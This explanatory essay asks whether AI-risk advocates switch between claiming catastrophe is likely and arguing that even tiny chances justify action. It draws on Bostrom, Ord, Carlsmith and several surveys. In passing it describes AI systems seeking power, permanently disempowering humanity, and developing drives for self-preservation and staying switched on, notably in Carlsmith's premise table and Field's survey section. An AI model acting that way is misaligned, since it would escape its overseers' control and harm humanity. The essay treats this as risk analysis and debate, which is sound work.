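# Do AI risk advocates contradict themselves, or do different advocates hold different probabilities?

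## The charge of inconsistency and the reply that different people are speaking

Since the early 2000s, researchers, philosophers and, more recently, company executives have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some think this is almost certain if development continues on its current course, while others put the chance nearer one in ten. They sometimes argue that catastrophe is likely, and sometimes that the stakes justify great effort even if the chance is tiny. Critics accuse them of switching between the two arguments as it suits them. A common reply is that each advocate has been consistent, and that the critics are treating the views of different people as if one person held them all.

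Both sides appeared in a May 2025 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worried about AI write. David Gross (2025), in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, posted a chapter by George Eliot whose narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves until they drive humans "altogether out of the field". One commenter, whom others in the thread call Matthew (apparently Matthew Barnett, who writes for the AI company Mechanize), argued that if a novelist could foresee the core worry in 1879, the case for doom cannot really depend on the technical details of modern machine learning. When others pushed back, he did not dispute the modest claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, which he said needs little evidence, but he argued that the claim that doom is likely needs much more. He wrote that there "appears to be a motte-and-bailey" between the two claims.

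The phrase comes from a type of medieval castle. The bailey is the open ground where people want to live, and the motte is the fortified mound they run to under attack. In everyday use, people play motte and bailey when they advance a bold claim, retreat to a safe one nearby when challenged, and return to the bold one once the challenger has gone. (Nicholas Shackel, the philosopher who coined the term, separated a doctrine with this shape from the fallacy of exploiting it.)

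The writer of one reply in the *AI Doomerism in 1879* thread could not tell whom Matthew meant and asked him for "concrete examples of specific people/public statements". The writer of another reply suggested that Matthew might be using "doom" to mean a chance above 50%. This writer thought that conceptual arguments a Victorian could follow do not justify going that high, and "definitely not >90%", but that going above 5% seemed entirely reasonable. The writer was very concerned despite not believing that doom was more likely than not.

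As an example of the bold claim, Matthew quoted the announcement of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which states without hedging that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. But the quotation does not show Yudkowsky or Soares retreating to the modest claim, and the commenter who defended 5% had never made the bold one. To support the accusation, a critic needs a speaker who makes the bold claim and retreats to the modest one, or a group that can be held to account as if it were one speaker.

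### The terms of the dispute

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's credence in existential catastrophe from AI. Tim Harford (2026) calls the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

People who quote a p(doom) often mean different things by it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The claim in the book announcement has no such time limit, and it is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A person could accept that claim in full and still have a low p(doom) because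 they expect that nobody will build superintelligence. "Doom" can also refer to different events. *Levels of Doom*, another LessWrong post, describes people who fear extinction but frame their case as one about existential risk, a category that also covers humanity surviving without power over its future. The post treats this as a motte and bailey too, though here people retreat from a worse outcome to a milder one, and the probability need not change.

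People who warn about AI risk differ on how likely catastrophe is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, is the best-known proponent of the *high-probability claim*, which holds that AI catastrophe is more likely than not, up to near certainty. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes a *Time* article in which Yudkowsky called everyone's death "the most likely result" of building superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances, and said he did not mean a remote chance. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at one in ten in his book *The Precipice* (2020). That is a typical *moderate estimate*, which here means a credence of very roughly 5 to 30 percent. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded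 people across much of this range, including MIRI. Surveys of AI researchers also find a wide spread of estimates.

The other framing depends on *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) supposes that mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying 0.001 by the little over eight billion people alive gives an expected saving of over eight million lives. The result is the same whether the risk starts at 2% or 90%, because only the reduction enters the calculation, so an optimist and a pessimist can both use this framing.

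The same arithmetic gives strange results when the probability is tiny and the prize is astronomical. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, a name Yudkowsky coined, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, gives a version in which God will flip a coin to send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do it is one in a bajillion, but he points out that the flip will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. One bajillionth of ten bajillion is ten, and half the time the coin would have sent everyone to heaven anyway, so handing over your wallet saves five people in expectation, yet almost nobody thinks you should do it.

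The *small-probability argument* about AI is the claim that the stakes are so large that even a tiny chance of catastrophe, or of preventing it, justifies great effort. A much-cited instance comes from a *New Yorker* profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which a commenter quoted beneath Wiblin's *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* (2015). According to the profile, Bostrom reasons that if there is even a 1% chance of a future with trillions of digital minds, cutting an existential threat by a billionth of a billionth of one percent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives. Another commenter reported that Bostrom denied putting the argument to the journalist that way, and someone else replied that it came straight from one of his papers.

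### The oscillation charge at its strongest

The *oscillation charge* is the accusation that AI risk advocates switch between the small-probability argument and the high-probability claim as it suits them. The two need not contradict each other, although a weak version of the charge says they do. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is 95% likely also thinks it is at least 1% likely, and may say so to a listener who will grant no more than that. Similarly, a doctor who is sure that a reluctant patient has pneumonia can still say that even a small chance of it would justify an X-ray. Duncan Sabien, who endorses the Yudkowsky and Soares book, gave this kind of defence when responding to a motte-and-bailey accusation on another forum. He said the statement at issue was "not at all in conflict" with the book.

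The better version of the charge concerns how advocates support their claims. An advocate who used only the framing that catastrophe is likely would have to produce evidence that it is. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and the usual arguments have several steps. If there are five steps and each has a 90% chance of holding given those before it, the conclusion has about a 59% chance of holding, so a claim of near certainty needs almost every step to be beyond serious doubt. Matthew had this burden in mind when he asked for stronger evidence.

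Somebody who offers only the small-probability argument has a different problem, which is to explain why the same reasoning does not oblige us to pay any mugger who promises a large enough reward. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, thinks that risks of one in a million and upward avoid this problem, since people routinely insure against them. But he is also wary of the argument that the future is so vast that we can more or less ignore the probability. He notes that a 10⁻²⁰ chance of winning 10⁴⁰ has the same expected value as a certain 10²⁰, but few people would treat the two as equivalent when deciding what to do. Even a modest threshold needs some defence. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* rests its case on at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and one reader objected that, without evidence to raise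 it, the chance for any given decade is far below 1%.

An advocate who is asked for evidence that doom is likely might reply that it doesn't have to be, because even a 1% chance of losing everything would be intolerable. If a critic then calls this a Pascal's mugging, the same advocate might reply that the chance isn't small, and that well-informed people think disaster probable. Each answer is fair by itself, and an advocate could give both sincerely. But if the advocate uses each answer to avoid the objection to the other, nobody ever defends the high probability or the practice of acting on tiny ones.

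The difference matters in practice because the two framings do not obviously support the same policies. A listener who accepts that the risk is "not zero" has accepted a reason for research and some caution. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and most people would want to hear more than "not zero" before agreeing to that. If an advocate persuades a listener of the weak claim and then uses it to justify the strong policy, the listener has a valid complaint, even though the advocate's statements were all consistent.

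A comment under Wiblin's post suggests that some advocates have at least been tempted to make this retreat. Wiblin had argued that most people who work on AI safety think their chances of affecting the outcome are "entirely macroscopic", so calling their argument a Pascal's mugging misses their reasons. A commenter on his side of the question described the tiny-chance argument, the motte in this case, as "a fallback position from which you can defend the work" against someone who thinks the work will almost certainly fail. The commenter said advocates should not use it, and added, "But I see the temptation." This is a single remark, more than a decade old, and it doesn't show that advocates habitually use the argument.

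AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* shows a milder problem. It replies that people who worry about AI generally do not ask anyone to overlook the improbability of disaster, and instead think disaster is "quite plausible, and maybe even probable". This answers the accusation of mugging. But "quite plausible" could describe Ord's one in ten, and "maybe even probable" is closer to MIRI's view, so readers cannot tell from that sentence which claim needs defending.

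### The different-people reply

Defenders of the *different-people reply* point out that the circle just described names nobody. They say that once a critic fills in names, its claims turn out to belong to different people. Yudkowsky makes the high-probability claim, and a commenter under Wiblin's post recalled him explicitly disavowing the small-probability argument in talks. Bostrom, if the profile is right, makes the small-probability argument. Ord and Hubinger give moderate estimates. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* concedes that "some very silly people" have reasoned from one-in-a-sextillion chances about the far future, and so attributes the argument to other people. Some critics accept that advocates share no single argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) begins by granting that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text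 that unites the AI safety community.

Spelled out, the reply has four premises:

1. The two framings come from different people.
2. No one speaker moves between them.
3. Conflicting statements by different people are not an inconsistency.
4. So nobody has anything to answer for.

Evidence about what individual advocates believe can settle whether the framings come from different people. A division into those who think catastrophe is more likely than not and those who argue from a tiny chance already looks too simple. Someone who puts the probability at one in ten fits neither group, so the division may leave out a large share of advocates.

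Even if advocates mostly fall into separate camps, a few of them could still tell one audience that doom is likely and another that a 1% chance is enough. It is fair to ask a critic who makes this accusation to name the people who switch. A critic who can't name any has not supported the accusation, but that doesn't prove that nobody switches. Proving that would require comparing what particular people have said at different times and to different audiences.

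The step about conflicting statements is the most intuitive of the four. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain and another gives 90%, at least one has misjudged the weather, but neither has contradicted herself, and the same is true of Ord and Yudkowsky.

The last step does not follow from the other three, although it reads like a conclusion from them. A firm might sell loft insulation through two salesmen. One sincerely believes that the insulation will almost certainly pay for itself within a year. The other doubts it, but thinks the insulation is cheap enough to be worth a gamble. The firm sends the confident salesman to trusting customers and the doubtful one to sceptical customers. The pitches come from different people, neither man switches, and neither contradicts himself. A customer who learns that a neighbour heard the other pitch still has a grievance against the firm.

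If two strangers sold insulation in different towns and had never heard of each other, no one would have a grievance. The cases differ in whether the speakers belong to a *coalition*, meaning people or organisations who act or speak together for a shared aim without sharing all their beliefs. A defender therefore needs a further premise about coalitions to get from the first three premises to the fourth. The premise could be that AI risk advocates do not form a coalition in any sense that matters, but this is hard to maintain of those who share funders, sign the same statements and repeat the same slogans. It could instead be that members of a coalition answer only for their own words. Few people accept that excuse from a political party whose candidates promise different things in different districts. A defender who asks only for the name of an individual who switched has assumed that premise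 without argument.

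## Why a ten percent estimate is not a small-probability argument

People who reply that different advocates hold different probabilities often cite Ord, who puts p(doom) at ten percent, and Yudkowsky, who puts it near certainty. Their disagreement explains why p(doom) figures vary, but neither of them argues from a tiny chance, so citing them doesn't show who makes the small-probability argument.

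### Three positions in their own texts

Bostrom makes it, in print. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That leaves room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, so lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. He then turns to a larger estimate, from an article he published in 2003, which assumes that most future minds will run on computers. It comes to 10⁵² lives. Giving that estimate only a 1% chance of being right, he arrives at the sum that the *New Yorker* reported, in which a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point of risk far outweighs a billion lives. (His inputs in fact give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, which is ten billion times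 more than he claims. The slip works against him and makes no difference to the argument.)

What he told the journalist hardly matters, because the calculation is in his own paper. He hedges it there, writing only that one "might" argue this way, and he warns in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value across lives. He knew these problems well, having earlier written a dialogue about Pascal's mugging for a philosophy journal.

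The tiny number in Bostrom's calculation is the size of the reduction in risk, and the 1% is the chance that the future is so large. The calculation does not include the probability of catastrophe. On the paper's opening page, Bostrom calls estimates of 10 to 20% for existential risk from all causes this century fairly typical among people who have examined the question, though he allows that the most reasonable figure might be much higher or lower. He can report these moderate estimates and make the small-probability argument in the same paper without contradicting himself, because the two concern different quantities. He does invite the critics' complaint when he writes that perhaps the strongest reason to judge the total risk significant is the enormous value at stake. That is fair if "significant" means important, but a reader could easily take the value of the future as evidence of how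 likely we are to lose it, which it is not.

Ord's one in ten, by contrast, is a probability of catastrophe. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a LessWrong post that reproduces thirteen pages of *The Precipice*, shows that the scenario he finds most plausible is an AI system permanently taking control of the future from humanity, which need not kill everyone. Ord starts from roughly even odds that within the century somebody will develop AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task, and he warns that his risk figures could easily be three times too high or too low. He thinks even a more sceptical reader who puts the risk at one in a hundred should treat it as a key global priority. He admits that AI is the most speculative case for a major risk in the book. His defence depends on the risk being large, because he argues that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more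 than a solid case for a very improbable one, such as an asteroid strike.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of a narrower event by an earlier date. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he asked how likely it is that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and so cause an existential catastrophe. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

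| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
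| Some deployed systems seek power in high-impact ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith regards the result, about 5%, as a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, because one could happen even if a premise turned out to be false. When he shared the report online in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he called its views "rough, unstable" and said they were his own, not Open Philanthropy's. In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to over 10%. In November 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no deadline and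 is not limited to power-seeking, so it doesn't show whether he had changed his mind again.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5%, but called that number "much too low". He gave an 85% chance that the relevant AI arrives by 2070, 95% that aligning it is as hard as Carlsmith's third premise supposes, and 95% that catastrophe follows, which multiply to about 77%. The claim in his later book with Yudkowsky can't be compared directly with these figures, because it has no date and assumes that someone builds superintelligence. Quoting only Soares's agreement with the 5% floor could make him sound moderate, but even 5% is vastly larger than a billionth of a billionth.

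### What makes a gamble Pascalian

Yudkowsky thinks that people who call AI risk a Pascal's wager are often reacting to the size of the stakes. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), he complained that people dismiss a gamble just because its payoff is huge. Pascal's argument is flawed because the probability is tiny and because rival possibilities, such as a god who punishes believers, may cancel it out. A gamble can have a large payoff without having either of these flaws.

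Yudkowsky later regretted inventing the term "Pascal's mugging", because people were using it for any high-stakes appeal to charity. His original puzzle needed far larger numbers than Bostrom's. In a few symbols, a mugger can describe so many victims that the stakes grow faster than the story's probability shrinks under any ordinary penalty for complexity. Yudkowsky does not think that claims about the ordinary physical universe raise this problem, even claims about its whole future. He has also rejected "multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts" in arguments about existential risk, because humanity faces several technologies that could each decide its future. He reasons that if one danger has only a tiny chance of mattering, another with equal stakes should have a better chance, and people should worry about that one instead.

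Where "tiny" begins is a matter of judgement. Lewis draws a cautious line at one in a million, and thinks that 10⁻¹⁰ is reasonably Pascalian and one in a hundred definitely is not. He defends the line with the example of pilots, who practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for them before each flight, even though a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours and very few of those failures lead to a fatal crash. Most of us find this admirable. Lewis also shows that a real danger can seem negligible if each exposure to it is considered separately. On his rough figures, crossing a road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury, but doing it every day for fifty years raises the chance to around 14%. Ord's 10% estimate is a hundred thousand times Lewis's line, and even Carlsmith's original 5% is fifty thousand times that line.

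Ozy Brennan, who wrote *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was in the next decade. They gave answers like 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave one in a sextillion and then appealed to the septillions of people who might live in the future. Brennan was gathering material for a magazine article and did not draw a proper sample, and someone who answers "10%" could still argue from a tiny chance in another conversation. But the answers are some evidence that people in the field do not hold the beliefs that the mugging accusation attributes to them.

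Brennan's own guess is that the chance of doom is perhaps 1%, about the chance that a random person has red hair. Brennan also argues that mere uncertainty about whether a technology will drive humanity extinct justifies heavy-handed regulation. Many people will think that too strong, but Brennan openly argues for a demanding policy without claiming that doom is likely.

### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

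Thornley thinks that people who respond to the accusation of Pascal's mugging by citing a high p(doom) are looking at the wrong probability. In his story about God's coin, the victim objects that the stranger's offer sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%. The stranger is right about that chance, but the offer is absurd because handing over the wallet has only a one-in-a-bajillion chance of changing the result.

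Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance of AI catastrophe if she stays in her present job. If she moved into safety research, she thinks she would have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and no chance of causing one. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe if she moves is therefore 49.9999%. She can say without contradicting herself that catastrophe is as likely as not and that her safety work will almost certainly make no difference. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the move would still save about 8,000 lives in expectation, since a little over eight billion people are alive. Her chance of preventing a catastrophe can't exceed 50%, because nobody can prevent one that was never going to happen, but the 50% estimate doesn't determine how far below that limit her chance is.

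Gowers used the same calculation to estimate that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. If a thousand mathematicians contributed equally to that cut, each would reduce the risk by one in a million, the same as the engineer. Gowers was explaining why he had agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman announced in September 2026. He was less worried than Tsimerman and did not know how worried he ought to be. He said that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position in some circles, but he did not adopt that estimate himself.

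A cut of 0.1 percentage points is one in a thousand, well above Lewis's line, and Gowers counts only people who are alive now. A hasty critic might still see the oscillation here, because he appeals to the stakes in one paragraph and gives an alarming number in the next. The argument is weakest where he supposes, for the sake of the calculation, that mathematicians could lower the risk that much.

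People disagree about how likely one person is to make a difference. Thornley thinks the chance is high enough, partly because his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor put the effect of almost any individual working on AI safety at around 50 in a million or less, and thought that devoting a career to it was Pascalian. Another replied that nobody would call a lottery Pascalian if it had a one-in-20,000 chance of winning and a positive expected return. The first contributor was happy to vote despite the long odds because voting takes so little effort. They disagreed about how much of a life to devote to one unlikely outcome, and a p(doom) of 10% or 90% would not settle that.

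Small contributions can also add up. If a thousand people each lowered the risk by 50 in a million, and their effects were additive, together they would lower it by five percentage points. It would be odd to consider the combined effort worthwhile but dismiss each person's contribution as a Pascal's mugging.

The worry largely disappears for governments. One commenter told Thornley that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually arguing about what society should do, and assume that society could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepted that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated, but insisted that the same assumption about a lone individual is not.

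The reply that the probabilities are not small is weaker for an extreme pessimist. Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain whatever anybody does must also think that governments and engineers have little chance of preventing it. One of Yudkowsky's readers raised this with him, suggesting that work on AI alignment stops being worth the effort when the odds of success fall to around one in a thousand. MIRI can answer this objection because it thinks doom is nearly certain only if someone builds superintelligence, which governments could prevent. Still, past some point a higher p(doom) can bring an advocate closer to a Pascal's mugging, contrary to the usual assumption that it always takes them further away.

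### The chance that the future is vast

A commenter under Brennan's post thought that Brennan had answered the wrong accusation. The commenter wrote that critics who compare Bostrom's reasoning to Pascal's wager are usually worried about the probability that septillions of people will ever live. That probability can be tiny when the risk of extinction is large, and a large risk makes it smaller, because a species that faces a serious risk of extinction every century is unlikely to last for millions of centuries.

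We can estimate how much this matters with a simple model in which every century carries the same extinction risk *r*, and this century is worth *v*, the next 2*v*, the one after 3*v*, and so on. If we remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk, we raise our chance of surviving it by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*² in expectation, so the reduction is worth *fv*/*r*. With a risk of 20% per century, removing all of this century's risk is worth five times as much as the century itself. That is plenty of reason to act, but it is far less than the value of 10⁵² lives.

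The astronomical figures depend on the risk falling sharply, so that a civilisation that survives the next century or so is fairly safe afterwards. Some philosophers find that credible, but it is a separate claim from any p(doom) and needs its own defence.

Ord's one in ten estimate of AI risk is too high to count as a tiny chance, but his pages on the length of the future can supply a premise for the small-probability argument. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a philosophical dialogue, the mugger gives Pascal extracts about how long Earth could support human life, taken from Bostrom, Ord's *The Precipice* and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. A critic can fairly ask how much of Ord's case depends on that long future.

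### Acting on belief without evidence

Some critics call an argument "Pascalian" without having a small probability in mind. Another contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that they object to people seeking political power or changing the law based only on subjective beliefs. Pascal argues that we should believe in God without evidence that he exists, once we accept his description of the bet. On this reading, a 10% estimate can be as Pascalian as 10⁻²⁰. Replying that the probability is high doesn't answer these critics, because they want to know where the probability came from.

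Advocates who give moderate estimates concede that their arguments and numbers are uncertain. Ord calls his case speculative. Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly", and notes that the people he most often discusses these questions with tend to be worried about them already. He gives his third premise 40%, and there is no record of past superintelligences to check that number against.

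One reader of Lewis's post proposed that a probability is Pascalian only if it is both ridiculously small and poorly grounded. Under this definition, a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction through a new asteroid-tracking programme could be worth acting on if good astronomical models supported it. Lewis shared the intuition but preferred to lower a weakly supported estimate, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and then take the lowered figure at face value.

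Lewis's way seems better, because ignoring a badly supported risk amounts to setting it at zero, and zero needs support too. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that looks empty but might contain a hungry lion. You have a reason to stay out even if nobody has measured how often such caves contain lions. Poor evidence can also raise an estimate. Suppose a study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the study is badly flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten thousand times the study's own figure.

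Discounting for weak evidence weakens some advocates' arguments more than others. If we cut Ord's estimate of one in ten by a factor of ten, we get one in a hundred, which he already thinks is enough to make AI a global priority. If we cut a 95% estimate by the same factor, we get under 10%, which no longer supports the claim that doom is likely. Advocates who say doom is nearly certain therefore have the most reason to avoid questions about evidence by changing the subject to the stakes.

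### What is left of the charge

To support the oscillation charge, a critic has to find an advocate who, when asked for evidence about the chance of catastrophe, answered with the size of the future or the value of a minute reduction in risk. The critic can no longer support the charge by quoting someone who thinks that catastrophe is as likely as not and that her own efforts will probably achieve nothing, and showing that an advocate's estimate is below 50% is not enough either.

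The reply that different people hold different probabilities is also weaker. Without Ord, its defenders can name few people on the small-probability side. Bostrom is the obvious candidate, but in his 2013 paper he treats a 10 to 20% risk as a typical estimate, so he is a poor example of someone who argues from a tiny chance because he thinks catastrophe improbable. The people in this dispute disagree more about how large the risk is than about whether it is tiny.

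## How widely estimates differ, and what the spread implies

If the high-probability claim and the moderate estimates belong to different people, a survey of those who work on AI risk should find both groups. Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran such a survey in May 2021, sending two questions to about 117 people and receiving 44 replies (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. For others who researched long-term AI topics, he had contacts pass the questions on to their colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

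Bensinger asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". In one question the cause was that humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety (the *neglected-research question*), and in the other it was that AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended (the *misalignment question*). The answers are close to p(doom) figures but not equivalent, because he set no date and did not mention extinction. A respondent could therefore count a pleasant future that fell far short of what was possible. One respondent found this confusing and tried to compromise between that reading and outright destruction.

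### MIRI and everyone else

The median answer was 20% on neglected research and 30% on misalignment. Bensinger published the individual answers without names but with the affiliations respondents chose to give, so we can compare organisations.

| Stated affiliation | People | Neglected research: mean | Lowest to highest | Misalignment: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 26–98% | 80% |
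| FHI | 10 | 19% | 8–50% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 2–25% | 21% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 5–25% | 35% |
| CHAI or Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 10–68% | 39% |
| None stated | 16 | 33% | 3–92% | 45% |

A seventeenth person with no stated affiliation gave ranges instead of single figures. The 22 people who named an organisation other than MIRI averaged about 19% on neglected research and 28% on misalignment. Both averages are more than fifty percentage points below those of the MIRI staff, as defenders of the different-people reply would predict.

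How much of the disagreement does this gap account for? Statisticians measure spread by the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. When a sample consists of two camps, its variance is the sum of a part due to the gap between the camps' averages and a part due to people differing from others in their own camp. To get the part between camps, we multiply the two camps' shares of the sample by each other and then by the square of the gap. For the 27 people who stated an affiliation, the neglected-research question gives

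(5/27) × (22/27) × (0.70 − 0.187)² ≈ 0.040.

The variance between the two camps, MIRI staff and everyone else, is 0.040, a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Within the camps, the variance is 0.078 among the MIRI staff and 0.026 among the others. Weighted by camp size, these average 0.036, a standard deviation of about 19 points. So about 53% of the total variance lies between the camps and 47% within them. On the misalignment question, the share between camps is 57%.

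Sorting people by camp explains just over half of the variation, which is a lot for a single distinction. A critic who collects alarming quotations from MIRI and milder ones from FHI is therefore probably quoting people who really disagree. But people in the same camp also differ. One MIRI employee put the neglected-research risk at 26% and another put it at 98%. Even the employee who gave 26% answered 66% on the misalignment question, explaining that developers might ignore a solution to the alignment problem or implement it badly, that safety might reduce capability so much that competition led to doom, or that the problem might have no solution.

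Not all the high estimates come from MIRI. Of the 43 people who gave single figures, nine put the neglected-research risk above 50%. Three of the nine gave their affiliation as MIRI and one as CHAI. The other five gave no affiliation, though some may have been MIRI staff who preferred not to say so. Another 29 of the 43 gave moderate estimates, from 5% to 30%.

The five MIRI respondents are enough to show that MIRI had no single view in 2021 and that at least some of its staff were close to certain of disaster, but they are too few to establish MIRI's average. Bensinger had sent the questions to 17 people there, and we don't know what the others thought. The 53% share of variance between camps describes these 27 people, not the field, because it depends on who is in the sample. Leaving out one of the five changes it to somewhere between 44% and 65%, depending on whom we drop. If MIRI staff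 had made up 2% of the sample instead of 19%, with the same averages and the same spread inside each camp, the gap between camps would have accounted for only about 16% of the variance.

Bensinger warned that his job at MIRI and his known pessimism might have affected who answered and what they said. In 2017 he had guessed that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like the neglected-research question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers (58%) who named one of those organisations did so. He thought the field had probably shifted since 2017, but the result also made him doubt his original guess. If an insider could misjudge his colleagues by that much, there is reason to be wary of advocates' claims about what "most researchers" in the field believe.

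Nobody in the survey gave a tiny probability. The lowest answers were 1.9% and 2%, both from one person at OpenAI, who added that they took such probabilities quite seriously even if they were low. Even 1.9% is nineteen thousand times Lewis's line of one in a million. The survey therefore supports the claim that high and moderate estimates come from different people. It offers no support for the claim that some other group of researchers makes the small-probability argument because they think the risk is minute. (Some of them may have used that argument anyway, because Bensinger asked for their probabilities and not for the reasons they give in public.)

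### A funder without a number

Estimates also differ within Open Philanthropy, which has paid for much of this work. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change how a panel of its employees thought about AI. Among other questions, it asked entrants how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that somebody develops AGI by 2070. It described AGI as AI that can cheaply learn to do nearly all economically valuable tasks. The panellists' own estimates ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

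In odds, that range runs from 19 to 1 against to an even bet. The panellists all answered the same conditional question, so the range can't be due to some of them expecting AGI sooner than others. One reader objected that a panel drawn only from Open Philanthropy staff risked groupthink. Groupthink may have affected the assumptions they shared, but it did not lead them to the same estimate.

Open Philanthropy had no p(doom) as an organisation in 2023. If a grant officer told one audience that the risk was 5% and a colleague told another that it was 50%, both could be giving their honest views, and both could be speaking for the organisation as accurately as anyone could.

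### Newer surveys

Field (2025) later surveyed a wider group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* The 111 respondents, about a tenth of those he emailed, had experience in machine learning. Most were academics, and no more than about ten were AI safety researchers. Despite the title, he did not report respondents' estimates of P(doom). He asked how much they agreed with nine statements and found that their answers formed two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

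Field's clusters do not match the two sides of the oscillation charge. They separate worried experts from unworried ones, while the different-people reply depends on a division among the worried. Someone who regards AI as a controllable tool is usually not warning about extinction at all. The clusters are also loose. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both items, at least 20% must have agreed with both, which is a sensible position for someone who has heard estimates of 90% and believes 5%.

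Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. He found that 63% of his respondents knew little or nothing about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about instrumental convergence, so their worry could explain their familiarity.

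A Harvard audience gave much higher probabilities than most researchers do. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk there on his book with Yudkowsky, followed by a discussion with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked 89 audience members before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. After the event, which lasted about an hour, 29 people chose a higher band than before, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. None of the ten self-described experts chose a higher band, and two chose a lower one.

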